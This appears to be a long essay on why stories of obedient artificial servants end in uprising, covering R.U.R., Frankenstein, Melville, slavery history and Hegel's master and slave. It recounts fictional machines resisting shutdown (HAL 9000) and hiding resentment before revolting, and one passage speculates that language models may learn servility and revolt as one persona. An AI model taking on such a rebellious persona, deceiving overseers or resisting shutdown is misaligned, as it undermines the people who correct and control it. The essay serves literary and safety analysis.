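# Why stories of obedient machines so often end in uprising

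## The plot and its standard example

Many stories about artificial servants follow the same course. People build a machine, or grow an android, to do their work, and it does the work. Then something shows that it has an inner life, such as pain, fear of being scrapped, or a desire of its own. It refuses an order and eventually turns on the people it served. A story with these steps is an uprising plot, and the being at its centre is a servant machine, whether it is made of metal, flesh or software. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from a book by the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes, includes the Terminator films, *The Matrix* and the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* among its robot takeovers.

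Most of the disagreement about what the plot means is about the servant's inner life, especially when its hostility begins. The servant may have resented its masters all along and hidden it behind obedience. Or the hostility may have come later, through a change of design or a bad order, in which case the obedience was real while it lasted. The two cases look identical to the masters until the revolt, and authors often don't say which is true.

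### *R.U.R.*

The standard example is Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which a firm called Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial workers on a remote island and ships them all over the world. Čapek wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague in January 1921. The word "robot" comes from it, though Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef. It derives from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed, which in turn comes from a Slavic root meaning "slave", as John Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. These first robots are flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes their flesh like dough in vats and spins their nerves in a mill.

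The firm grew out of the work of two Rossums. The elder, a scientist, wanted to make a man complete to the last gland, to prove that nobody needed God. His nephew wanted workers, so he removed whatever a weaver or a clerk could do without, such as the ability to feel happy or play the violin. "The best sort of worker is the cheapest worker," says Harry Domin, the managing director. The robots cost 120 dollars each with clothing, last up to twenty years, remember everything and want nothing. When a visitor named Helena Glory refuses to believe that Domin's typist, Sulla, is a robot, he offers to have Sulla cut open. Sulla does not object, and explains that she understands death only as ceasing to move.

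Helena has come on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to set the robots free, which the managers find charming and absurd. They let slip that every so often a robot falls silent, smashes whatever it is holding and grinds its teeth. They call this "robot cramp", put it down to a production fault and scrap the robot, but Helena says at once that it is the soul. They also reveal that Dr. Gall, the head of research, is working on nerves for pain to protect the stock from damage, because robots that feel nothing push their hands into machinery and lose fingers. Helena asks whether pain will make the robots any happier, and Gall cheerfully admits that it will do the opposite.

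Ten years later, Helena is married to Domin. Human workers have revolted and smashed robots, the robots have received weapons to defend themselves, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people on their commander's orders. The robots of *R.U.R.* thus kill on a huge scale well before they disobey anybody. Women everywhere have stopped having children, as if humanity were no longer needed.

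The robot who refuses is Radius, who works in the library and has just gone on a rampage among the factory's moulds. Helena has her old nanny bring him to her room before the others can scrap him. He tells her he will not work for people because robots can do anything and people only give orders. She asks whether anyone has harmed him, and he names no injury. "I wish to have no master," he says. She promises that nobody would command him and he would be just like a human being, and he answers that he wishes to be the master of others. When she offers him other robots to supervise, he replies, "I wish to be the master of people." He goes from wanting freedom to wanting command within a few lines, despite Helena's offers of equality.

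The step is even clearer in the Czech. Kamila Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that Czech verbs do not need a pronoun, and that Radius leaves out the word for "I" until he asks to be master of humans. Kinyon, who reads the scene through Hegel's account of master and slave, also distinguishes Radius's deliberate outburst from the cramp, which seems to happen to a robot against its will. Dr. Gall reaches much the same diagnosis after sticking a needle in Radius's hand and watching him wince. He tells Helena, who has already written the note that saves Radius from being scrapped, that the outburst was not a cramp and may have been rage or defiance.

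Later that morning Helena burns both copies of old Rossum's manuscript, hoping that without robots people will have children again. She does not know that the managers were counting on it as leverage, since robots cannot make more robots without the formula. The mail ship then arrives on time, to great relief, but it carries only leaflets with orders for the world's robots to exterminate mankind, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work.

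With the house surrounded, the managers argue about who is to blame, and Čapek has them offer several explanations. Gall confesses that for three years he has secretly been altering the robots' "irritability", and that this made them conscious of their strength. Helena says she begged him to do it because she thought that robots who were more like people would understand people and hate them less. Domin replies, "Nobody could hate man as much as man!" Alquist, the firm's builder, blames everyone who took part, as well as the shareholders' profits. Busman, the commercial director, blames the number of robots. He reckons that Gall changed a few hundred at most, about one in a million, so the experiment can hardly matter. In his view, customers wanted robots, the firm supplied them, and once robots were stronger than people an uprising was bound to follow.

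Busman's sum is right, but the plot supports Gall more than Busman allows. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of Gall's robots. So is Damon, the best of them, whom Gall sold to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots form their first union. The synopsis printed with the English stage version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) resolves the quarrel by making the altered few the "ringleaders" of a world revolt. Čapek does not say why millions of unaltered robots follow them. The leaflet is a list of instructions, so they may be carrying it out as they have always carried out instructions.

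Busman goes out to buy off the robots with half a billion in cash and dies on the garden fence, which his colleagues have electrified. The robots break in and kill everyone except Alquist, who lays bricks when he is worried. Radius spares him because "He works with his hands like a robot", and tells him that he will now serve robots.

In the last act the victorious robots are dying out. They have dug, built and manufactured until they have no room left to store the goods, but the machines that should produce new robots turn out lumps of bloody meat. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder and cannot. When he asks why they destroyed mankind, they give several answers. They say that they wanted to be like people, and that they had to become the masters because people gave them weapons. Damon tells him to read the history books and says that being human requires killing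 and domination. One robot adds that pain and horror have changed them, and another says, in Kinyon's translation, "We have become souls." They say this after the massacre, so by their own account at least part of their inner life developed after the revolt.

Damon then orders Alquist to experiment on living robots, and Alquist picks Damon. Damon screams under the knife, urges Alquist to go on cutting, and staggers out wrapped in a bloody sheet, crying that he wants to live. Two of Gall's robots, Primus and a female robot named after Helena, each offer to die in the other's place. Alquist sees that they are in love and sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

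English-speaking audiences first saw the play in a stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair that differs slightly from the fuller text. It turns the last act into an "epilogue", gives Radius much of Damon's part, and cuts the closing speech in which Alquist gives thanks that life will survive through love. It also adds a line in which Helena suspects that the cramp is "a sort of revolt". These changes make the uprising plot tidier, with Radius as the single rebel from the first refusal to the dissecting room.

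Jordan sees in the play the pattern for later robots as slaves struggling against their condition. That description fits Radius, but not Sulla or her fellow robot Marius, who would take her to the dissecting room without pity because he does not know what pity is. The only evidence of hidden hostility in the ordinary robots is the cramp, and the play never establishes whether Helena or the managers are right about it. Gall built Radius to be different. The play can therefore be read as showing the same creature first obeying and then revolting, or as showing two kinds of robot, the second of which killed the firm's customers.

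### Four endings and two forerunners

Stories about servant machines end in at least four ways, and an explanation that suits one ending may not apply to another. But it is easy to remember every story about a dangerous machine as an uprising, and even careful readers do it. Literary Hub, for example, says that one of old Rossum's own creatures killed him, but in the play people find him dead in his laboratory.

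*R.U.R.* ends in a revolt from resentment, at least for Radius. In this plot, the servant comes to hate or despise the people who command it and attacks them for that reason.

In other stories the servant does harm because it goes on obeying. In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He chops the broom in two, and both halves go on fetching water while the house floods. The broom acts without malice, carrying out its order without taking account of what the apprentice wanted. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) applies the same idea to a whole planet, with robots ordered to keep people from harm.

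A servant may also refuse because its orders conflict, or because it wants to go on existing. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts, which it cannot reconcile with its duty to report accurately. The conflict causes it to make errors, and when the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it acts to stop them. HAL shows no sign of resenting service, and it takes the success of the mission more seriously than anyone else on board.

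In other stories, the servants stay loyal. In Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), the robot Adam Link wants to serve a human master, but his maker dies in an accident and armed men come after Adam for murder. He fights back at first. Then he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*, understands from it why people fear him, gives up revenge and prepares to destroy himself. Isaac Asimov began "Robbie", about a sympathetic robot, two months after he read Binder's story, and went on to write a long series about robots that cannot harm people by design. (His own collection was titled *I, Robot* over his objections.) As in *R.U.R.*, the robots in these stories are made, obey and develop inner lives, but their inner lives do not lead them to revolt.

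The two best-known older tales that people usually cite as forerunners of the uprising plot fit it poorly. One is the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with a holy name or word. In the later versions it works as a servant, fetching water or guarding the community. When it becomes dangerous, it usually runs amok without a grievance, because the rabbi forgets to take the name out of its mouth before the Sabbath or because it keeps growing until nobody can control it. It often cannot speak, let alone demand to be master as Radius does in *R.U.R.*, and it is closer to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

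The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) has a grievance, which it argues eloquently, but it was not made to serve. Victor Frankenstein wanted to discover the secret of life and to have a new species bless him as its creator, and he ran from the creature as soon as it opened its eyes. It never obeys him, because he never gives it anything to do, and it resents being abandoned. When it speaks of mastery, it claims to be the master: "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Jordan calls the debt of *R.U.R.* to *Frankenstein* substantial, and he is surely right about the makers' pride and the bloodshed that follows. But Čapek added the years of useful service, and without them there is no uprising plot in the sense used here.

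### Five explanations, and a question about language models

One explanation for why these stories so often end in revolt is historical. The robot stands in for the slave and the serf, and its rebellion recalls theirs and their owners' fear of it. Another comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that a self needs recognition as a free self from someone it recognizes in turn. A master cannot get that from a slave, so the relation is unstable from the start. Psychoanalytic critics draw on Sigmund Freud and treat the machine that comes alive as something people pushed out of awareness and now meet again in disguise. A more deflating explanation is that drama needs conflict, and a servant who always obeys provides little. Finally, the stories may be roughly right that a servant capable enough to be worth having is hard to keep obedient, whatever it is made of. Several of these explanations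 could be true together, but they predict different stories. For instance, the need for conflict can explain the story of the enchanted broom, but Hegel's account cannot.

The question now matters in practice because of how engineers make language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and so learns to continue a sermon or a villain's speech in the appropriate manner. Pretraining collections contain a lot of text like the 1923 version of *R.U.R.*, which is free on Project Gutenberg. The pretrained model can play many personas, or characters whose traits tend to go together. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to select and refine one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. The Assistant is an artificial being made to serve, and it mostly obeys, which puts it at the second step of a well-known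 plot. Some people therefore suspect that models have learned servility and revolt as traits of a single persona, so that evoking servility makes revolt more likely. If so, training a model to be more submissive could add to the risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers and users intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. But the fiction also includes loyal robots such as Adam Link and Robbie, and a model might equally have learned the loyal robot and the rebel as two separate characters, much as Čapek's factory may have made two kinds of robot.

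## The uprising as a memory of slavery and forced labour

People who live off forced labour have good reason to fear those who do it. Slaveholders lived with that fear for centuries, and factory owners later felt something similar. According to the historical explanation, their societies carried this fear into stories about machines, so the robot revolts because slaves and workers did, or because their masters kept expecting them to. The word "robot", introduced in *R.U.R.*, comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The explanation should also show why the servant in these stories so often seems content until the day it attacks, which a general unease about servants does not account for.

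### Tools in place of slaves

The comparison between machines and slaves is more than 2,300 years old, and it began without any fear of the machine. In *Politics*, Aristotle calls the slave a living possession and a tool that ranks above other tools, because those need a hand to guide them. He says that if a shuttle could weave by itself, like the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of the god Hephaestus that moved on their own in legend, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves." He does not suggest that the shuttle would object to the work.

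Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and that they and their masters were friends with a common interest. Where slavery rested "merely on law and force", he expected hostility between them. He applied neither idea to the shuttle he imagined weaving by itself.

Other Greeks pictured automata as substitute slaves. According to *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, a study of ancient automata, Athenians found such machines plausible because slaves gave them a model of what one would do. In a comedy by Crates from the fifth century BC, a character promises a world without slaves, in which the table comes when called and the cup goes off to wash itself. Plato comes closest to imagining trouble when he compares the statues of Daedalus, which wander off unless tied down, to runaway slaves. Running away was an ordinary form of slave resistance, but the statues do not go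 on to kill their sculptor.

Greek history counts against the simplest version of the historical explanation, in which stories of machine uprisings come from memories of real revolts. The Greeks had both slaves and revolts. The helots, the serfs of Sparta, rose against their masters in the 460s BC and held out for years, yet Greek writers of the next century were still joking about obedient furniture.

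Renaissance stories show more anxiety about artificial servants. In *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today*, Kevin LaGrandeur (2013) describes a paradox in stories about scholars who make or conjure servants. The master gains power through the servant but has to give up some control in return, and the two may eventually swap roles. LaGrandeur's examples include the talking bronze head in Robert Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, which Bacon builds to put a wall around England, and the spirits that work for Prospero in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*.

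The link to real slavery is clearest in recipes for making artificial beings. *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (LaGrandeur, 2014) describes *The Book of the Cow*, an early work of magic that explains how to grow a homunculus, or small human being, inside a cow or a sheep. The creature can report on distant events, and its maker can cut it open alive and smear its fluids on his feet to walk on water. Cornelius Agrippa, a sixteenth-century writer on magic, classed such beings with automata, as things without souls. His contemporary Paracelsus grouped American Indians with nymphs, satyrs and giants because he thought they all lacked reason. Theologians of the period used this supposed lack of reason, along with Aristotle's idea of the natural slave, to defend forcing American Indians to work. The golem's muteness served a similar purpose, because the scholars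 who denied it speech considered speech the mark of a rational soul.

So by the sixteenth century, Europeans were justifying artificial servants and colonial slaves with the same argument, but their stories about the two did not yet end the same way. Greene's bronze head speaks three times while Bacon is asleep, and then a magical hammer smashes it. In *The Tempest*, the obedient spirit Ariel complains about the work, asks for the liberty that Prospero has promised, and eventually gets it. Shakespeare gives the revolt to a separate character, Caliban, who plots to murder Prospero and is a native of the island, not a manufactured servant.

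### Haiti and Frankenstein's creature

In August 1791 enslaved people on the northern plain of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, set fire to the sugar plantations and killed many of their owners. The colony had nearly half a million slaves and perhaps 30,000 whites. The former slaves defeated French and British armies, and in 1804 they founded the state of Haiti, whose first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the French who remained. Far more Black people than white died in the war, but slaveholders in Jamaica and South Carolina were haunted by the white deaths. Newspapers carried the story across Europe, and Susan Buck-Morss thinks Hegel was following it.

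Haiti is useful to the historical explanation because the planters had been so sure that their slaves would not revolt. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot quotes a colonist named La Barre, who wrote to his wife in France in 1790 that the slaves were tranquil and obedient and that the colonists slept with their doors and windows open. "A revolt among them is impossible," he wrote. Trouillot argues that the colonists could not conceive that slaves might organize to win their freedom, and that they kept explaining the revolt away after it had begun. La Barre closely resembles the managers in *R.U.R.*, who mistake robot cramp for a production fault.

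A British politician soon connected slave revolt with an artificial man. On 16 March 1824 George Canning, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons about the government's plans for slaves in the West Indies. In Trinidad, overseers would no longer whip women or drive men to work with the whip, and slaves could save money and buy their freedom. Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, wanted to go further and free the slaves' children. Canning replied that the slave had a man's strength "but the intellect only of a child". He said that freeing the slave suddenly would produce something like the monster in "a recent romance", whose hero builds a human form with the sinews of a giant, cannot give it a sense of right and wrong, and recoils from what he has made.

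The romance was *Frankenstein*, then six years old, and Canning also referred to real revolts. He mentioned "unfortunate occurrences" in Demerara, where thousands of slaves had risen the previous August. Many of them believed that the British government had granted them freedom and the planters were hiding it. He told the House that Jamaica was unlikely to resist the reforms for long, with St. Domingo beside it as a warning. He also warned members that a heated debate could raise false hopes among the slaves and endanger white lives.

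No other document from the period ties the fear of slaves to the fear of an artificial being so neatly. But Canning's use of the novel to describe slaves does not show that Shelley drew on slavery to create her creature. Canning also changed the story. Shelley's creature reads Milton, knows right from wrong and turns violent after people reject it. Canning's has no grievance, and is dangerous because it is strong and ignorant when its master lets it go. That version suited an audience that included slaveholders, since it gave them no part in causing the violence.

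### Melville's two servants

Herman Melville's *The Bell-Tower* (1855) portrays a machine as a slave. A mechanic named Bannadonna builds a tower for an Italian city and makes an iron figure with manacled arms to strike the hours. The figure is a trial model for a new kind of serf, "more useful than the ox" and as patient as an ass, that will do the work of mankind. Bannadonna plans to call this serf Talus, and the narrator calls it a Helot, after the Spartan serfs. At one o'clock on the first day, the crowd hears a dull thud instead of a bell. The magistrates climb the tower and find Bannadonna dead, with the figure standing over him, its arms raised as if to strike again.

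The narrator passes on an explanation of Bannadonna's death, warning that some links in it may be missing. In this account, Bannadonna had wound up the figure to come out at one o'clock and then became absorbed in retouching a face on the bell. The figure slid along its oiled track and struck at the proper place, but his head was in the way. "So the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him." On this account, the iron slave, which looks like the first robot murderer, belongs with Goethe's broom among the servants that do harm by carrying out their orders.

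Melville at first encouraged the opposite reading. When *Putnam's Monthly* printed the story in August 1855, its epigraph compared the forces man puts to work to "negroes", who serve him sullenly and "while serving, plot revenge". The epigraph explicitly attributed latent resentment to machinery, in a country that held more than three million people in slavery. Melville dropped it when he collected the story in *The Piazza Tales* the following year. That was probably wise, because the clockwork in the story cannot plot anything.

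Bannadonna is the one in the tower who hides his contempt. He is a foundling who bows to the magistrates and calls himself their vassal, but one of them senses a "sardonical disdain" beneath the humility. This detail supports the literary scholar Wendy Nielsen's reading of the iron slave as a stand-in for the white artist in an industrial economy. Nielsen thinks the story disguises the horrors of American slavery by using the word for the anxieties of white professionals. Her reading explains Bannadonna well, but it explains the manacles less well, since a bell-striker hardly needs them.

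Later in 1855 *Putnam's* serialized Melville's *Benito Cereno*, which has no machine in it but has more to do with the uprising plot. Amasa Delano, a good-natured American captain, boards a battered Spanish slave ship off the coast of Chile and spends the day with its sickly commander, Don Benito Cereno. Cereno's servant Babo never leaves his side. Babo holds Cereno up when he faints and shaves him with great care, and Delano is so charmed that he offers to buy Babo. Delano finds the other Africans picturesque. Seeing women and children sheltering under an upturned boat, he suggests that if Cereno had more boats, his "negroes" could help by tugging at the oars.

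When Delano leaves, Cereno jumps into his boat and Babo leaps after him with a dagger. The Africans had seized the ship long before Delano came aboard. They had killed the man who owned them, and Babo has stayed beside Cereno all day to make sure he doesn't reveal it. Even Atufal, a giant who comes before Cereno in chains every two hours and refuses to beg his pardon, is only pretending to be a prisoner.

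Melville took the plot of *Benito Cereno* from the memoirs of Amasa Delano, who in 1805 had boarded a ship seized by the enslaved people aboard. Melville renamed the ship the *San Dominick*, an allusion to Saint-Domingue. John Pistelli's *Herman Melville, Benito Cereno* (2017) calls the story a coded protest against slavery. Melville may have written in code partly because his family relied in part on the generosity of his father-in-law, Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, who enforced the law that returned runaway slaves to their owners.

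In an uprising plot, the servants obey first and revolt later. In Melville's *Benito Cereno*, the revolt on the *San Dominick* has already happened, and Babo is at his most obedient while he is in command. Delano wrongly treats good service as evidence of good feeling. A reader who learns from his mistake will find the most obliging robots in fiction the most sinister.

### Sambo, Nat and the hidden transcript

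Delano sees a devoted servant and then, a moment later, a murderous rebel, and white Southerners had stock characters for both. The historian John Blassingame described them in *The Slave Community* (1972). "Sambo" was loyal, lazy, cheerful and childlike, and happy to belong to his master. "Nat", whose name came from the rebel Nat Turner, was cunning, savage and bent on revenge. (Blassingame also found a third type, "Jack", who worked well if his master treated him well and turned sullen if not. Fewer people remember Jack, although he sounds much the most like a real employee.)

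Blassingame was partly answering Stanley Elkins, who had argued in 1959 that plantations were so closed and brutal that they really turned many slaves into Sambo. Blassingame found a wide range of personalities in the autobiographies of former slaves, along with a good deal of acting. He also thought the stereotypes depended on each other, because the more white people feared Nat, the harder they tried to believe in Sambo to calm that fear.

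Turner's history shows why the belief was so fragile. In August 1831 he led a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia, in which the rebels killed about 55 white people, starting with the household where he lived. In the confession that the lawyer Thomas Gray published afterwards, Turner calls the head of that household, Joseph Travis, "a kind master" who had "placed the greatest confidence" in him. Like Radius, who names no injury, Turner says he had no cause to complain. Gray had his own reasons for printing this, and some of the words may not be Turner's. But slaveholders read the confession, and it must have alarmed them.

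Nine years earlier, a court in Charleston, South Carolina, had hanged 35 Black men for a conspiracy it attributed to Denmark Vesey, a free carpenter. Several of them were trusted servants in the governor's house. The historian Michael Johnson argued in 2001 that the court had largely invented the plot through coerced testimony. If he was right, the case is even better evidence of what slaveholders imagined, because they saw men like Nat Turner among the governor's servants even though there had been no revolt.

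Sambo and Nat are opposite stereotypes, and a novelist could make them separate characters, as Shakespeare did with Ariel and Caliban. But a slaveholder could never be certain which of the two a cheerful and reliable servant was. That uncertainty makes it easy to imagine a single person who behaves like Sambo in front of the slaveholder and like Nat out of his sight.

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott distinguishes between the public and hidden transcripts of subordinates. The public transcript is what they say and do in front of the powerful, and it consists largely of what the powerful want to hear. The hidden transcript is what they say among themselves, out of their masters' hearing. One of Scott's examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook whom a white governess, Mary Livermore, knew as quiet and deferential. When the master beat Aggy's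 daughter, Aggy stayed silent until he had left, then burst out in front of Livermore with a vision of the day when white people's blood would run on the ground. In Scott's view, Aggy had held the same grievance all along and spoke differently because her audience had changed.

This is the best historical case for imagining obedience and revolt in the same character. But hidden transcripts require subordinates who share an injury and have somewhere to talk about it. Aggy was angry because a man had beaten her child. A newly made robot has no child and no memory of freedom, so the obvious source of the suspicion that it holds a grudge is the audience's knowledge of human servants.

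Until the last act of *R.U.R.*, almost every scene takes place in the managers' rooms, and the audience never overhears robots talking among themselves. It learns about their union from a newspaper and about their plans from a leaflet. If the ordinary robots have a hidden transcript, the audience doesn't hear it, and so is in much the same position as La Barre.

### Robots as workers

By 1920 Europeans had more recent revolts to think about. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Tobias Higbie, 2012), a history of the reception of *R.U.R.*, places the play among the strikes of the period and the Russian Revolution, which had produced a self-proclaimed workers' state. The play's rebels use the language of the time when they address the "Robots of the world", and they have a Central Committee. Domin's last idea for controlling them is an employer's response to international solidarity. He would build a factory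 in every country to make "national robots" who will hate each other. In New York the actors playing robots wore matching grey tops and black trousers, and the poster showed clenched fists.

When *R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922, reviewers divided over the rebels largely along class lines. John Corbin of the *New York Times* connected the play with *The Revolt Against Civilization*, a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who explained revolutions as the hatred of inferior people for their superiors. Robert Allerton Parker saw the robots as a proletariat that threatened to swamp civilization by sheer numbers. He complained that Čapek had made them sterile, because he thought the trouble with real workers was that they multiplied. William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, blamed philanthropists. He wrote that factories told the worker not to think, and then reformers built him libraries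 and made him want better things. Helena does much the same for the robot Radius when she finds him a place in the library.

The labour press sided with the robots. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, assured readers that the "people" whom the robots exterminate are only the ruling class. The electrical workers' union admired the robots' "gift for revolt and aspiration for power" and noted with approval that they had formed a union. Victor Olander of the Illinois State Federation of Labor used the play in his convention speeches to criticise his fellow unionists. He said unions had ignored the unskilled workers in automated plants and so had let a kind of robot grow up in industry.

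These reviews show that audiences recognized workers in the robots and took the uprising as a comment on real revolts. They are weaker evidence of why Čapek wrote it. Higbie quotes a letter in which Čapek explains why he gave up an earlier ending where the robots simply won. He had led his "dull mechanisms" wherever he wanted, and he grew afraid that somebody else might lead "the ignorant mass man" in the same way against the world and God. This fear of a leader with obedient followers fits the millions of ordinary robots who carry out the instructions on a leaflet, but not Radius, who refuses to take orders from anyone.

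Over the following decade, both the fear and the robots changed. In 1927 newspapers made an "Electrical Man" out of Televox, a voice-operated switch from the engineering company Westinghouse. A metal automaton called Eric Robot arrived in New York in January 1929 with "R.U.R." across its chest, and a revival of the play that year put the robots in riveted helmets. In 1931, during the Depression, the American Federation of Musicians ran advertisements against the robot that was replacing cinema orchestras with "canned music". The *New York Times* observed in 1933 that the robot had once stood for men reduced to machines and now stood for machines raised almost to the level of men. The new robot put people out of work just by doing its job, whether or not it had a grievance. Higbie argues that this change pushed the revolutionary worker out of sight. He partly credits labour writers, who had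 fought the picture of workers as a mindless mass, and partly blames capital's power over how people imagined industry.

The change is a rough test of the historical explanation. If robot stories reflect people's fears about those who work for them, the robots should change when the fears do, and the popular image of robots did change in the 1930s. But the uprising plot came back, and it has flourished in decades when few cinema-goers expected a workers' revolution. As Higbie points out, the Cylons of the recent *Battlestar Galactica* are sleek and corporate, and their past as servants is mostly background. Slavery and strikes may have started the plot, but something else must be keeping it going, even if only the habit of copying earlier stories.

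### Robots and race

Memories of slavery also shaped ideas about robots in the United States. Higbie describes a 1926 General Electric advertisement with the headline "Slaves" and a drawing of a dark-skinned man under a heavy load. According to the text, electric motors "are America's slaves". Sixty years after abolition, the advertisement offered readers the comforts of a slaveholder without the guilt of enslaving people.

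Comparisons between Black people and machines were made in both directions. In *The Sound of Culture* (2016), the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei describes how the showman P. T. Barnum in 1835 exhibited Joice Heth, an elderly enslaved woman whom he advertised as George Washington's 161-year-old nurse. When ticket sales fell, a letter in a newspaper claimed that Heth was really an automaton made of whalebone, rubber and springs, and people came back for another look. Chude-Sokei argues that white audiences' habit of treating a Black woman as property and entertainment prepared them to accept machines in the same roles.

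Science fiction writers sometimes compared robots to slaves themselves. In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury find some old robots that call them "Master" and cannot move without a human rider. One of the men explains that the makers gave the robots "good, healthy slave complexes" to calm public fears. The makers had built in the docility that the Sambo stereotype attributed to slaves. Isiah Lavender III, in *Race in American Science Fiction* (2011), treats robots and androids as ethnic groups produced by technology, and argues that the genre has been dealing with race even in stories that never mention it. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on slavery supports part of this. It notes that science fiction rarely confronts American slavery directly and often moves the subject onto aliens, robots and androids. It adds that recent writers no longer suggest the likeness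 between robots and slaves but assume it.

If the rebel machine descends from Nat, however, it is odd that it is so often white. The Terminator looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger, and white actors play all the escaped androids in *Blade Runner* (1982), although its opening text says that they work as slaves. "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, finds the same pattern in film, stock images, humanoid robots and voice assistants. Cave and Dihal suggest that white audiences associate intelligence and power with whiteness, so a machine capable of defeating them has to look white. They also suggest that white machine servants let people imagine a life of leisure without people of colour, even as servants. Both ideas are plausible, but they risk making the theory unfalsifiable, since Black and white robots alike would count as evidence of slavery's legacy. Hollywood's habit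 of giving the best parts to white actors probably explains much of the casting.

Slavery ended through an uprising in Haiti, but elsewhere in the Americas it ended mainly by law, sometimes after a war, and many individuals ran away or bought their freedom. Some fiction follows these other routes. In Terry Pratchett's *Feet of Clay* (1996), golems begin buying their freedom, much as Canning wanted slaves in Trinidad to do. But the stories usually end in the uprising that slaveholders dreaded, which suggests that they reflect slaveholders' fears more than the experience of slaves.

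### Revolts without Atlantic slavery

Stories of dangerous artificial servants are older than the Atlantic slave trade, and they appear in places that it barely touched. Bohemia, where Čapek grew up, had no colonies or plantations, but it did have *robota*, the forced labour that peasants owed their lords. In 1775 thousands of Bohemian peasants rose against these labour dues and marched on Prague, and soldiers put down the revolt. One of its centres was Rtyně, a few miles from Čapek's birthplace. Čapek need not have had this revolt in mind. A Czech audience in 1921 could connect forced labour with revolt without having heard of Haiti or Nat Turner.

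Many of the older European stories do little to weaken the historical explanation, because they don't involve a revolt by resentful machines. The golem usually has no grievance, and the bronze head never attacks anybody. If resentful machines became common only after the slave revolts and strikes of modern times, that timing strengthens the explanation.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that similar stories appear far from Europe. In the *Popol Vuh*, the sacred book of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala, the gods make a flawed race of wooden people, whose household goods rise against them. The grinding stones complain that the wooden people have ground maize on their faces day and night, and threaten to grind them in return. The pots complain of being burned. The surviving text dates from after the Spanish conquest, but the idea did not come from Europe, because a Moche mural in northern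 Peru, more than a thousand years old, shows weapons with arms and legs taking human prisoners. Japan, whose friendly robots critics often contrast with Western ones, has a late medieval tale in which old tools, thrown out after years of faithful service, come to life and kill people in revenge before converting to Buddhism.

The tools in these stories serve, suffer and rebel, and they give their reasons. Forced labour may be necessary for the uprising plot, but it cannot explain why Maya grinding stones rebelled and Greek crockery did not. A defender of the historical explanation can point out that the Maya kept slaves, that Andean rulers demanded labour from their subjects, and that medieval Japan had bonded servants. But it would be hard to find a large agricultural society without some kind of forced labour. The Greeks had plenty of it, along with real revolts and legends of moving statues,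 yet they imagined a cup that quietly went off to wash itself.

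## Hegel's master and slave applied to machines

The grinding stones of the *Popol Vuh* and the discarded tools of the Japanese tale both complain about their owners, so stories of resentful servants evidently do not depend on Atlantic slavery or modern factories. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel offered a reason that would apply anywhere. In a few pages of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he argued that mastery fails because the master wants a kind of recognition that a slave cannot give. Critics have used those pages to explain why robots rebel. But nobody rebels in Hegel's version, and twentieth-century readers largely supplied the revolt that many people remember.

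### The lord and the bondsman

Hegel thinks that a mind cannot come to know itself as free on its own. In J. B. Baillie's English translation, *The Phenomenology of Mind*, a self exists "only by being acknowledged or 'recognized'" by another self. Jaarte (2024) explains in *Colonial Slavery, the Lord-Bondsman Dialectic, and the St Louis Hegelians* that the mind has already tried to prove its independence by destroying the things it desires. That doesn't work, since a meal cannot confirm that the person eating it is free. Only another free self can confirm this, and it must do so voluntarily. Recognition therefore has to be mutual, with each side treating the other as it wants to be treated.

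When two such selves first meet, each is certain of its own freedom but sees the other as just another object. Each also wants to show that it is more than an animal clinging to life, which it can do only by risking its life. So they fight, and each tries to kill the other.

If one of them kills the other, the fight has been pointless, because the dead cannot recognize anybody. The survivor still has only his private certainty and no one to confirm it. Hegel concludes that life matters to a self as much as freedom does. The fight can have a useful result only if both live, so one has to give in. Hegel says very little about the moment of surrender, except that the loser could not break free of his attachment to life. The loser becomes the bondsman and the winner the lord.

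The lord now seems to have everything. The bondsman works on things and the lord enjoys them, without having to struggle with the material himself. The bondsman also acknowledges him as lord. But the lord regards the bondsman as little better than a thing, so the acknowledgement is worthless to him, rather like applause from an audience that he has ordered to clap. He went into the fight to have an independent self confirm his freedom, and he has come out with a dependent one. He depends on the bondsman in turn, both for his standing as lord and for everything he consumes. (Hegel does not say that the lord forgets how to do things for himself. The helpless master is a later elaboration, though an easy one to make.)

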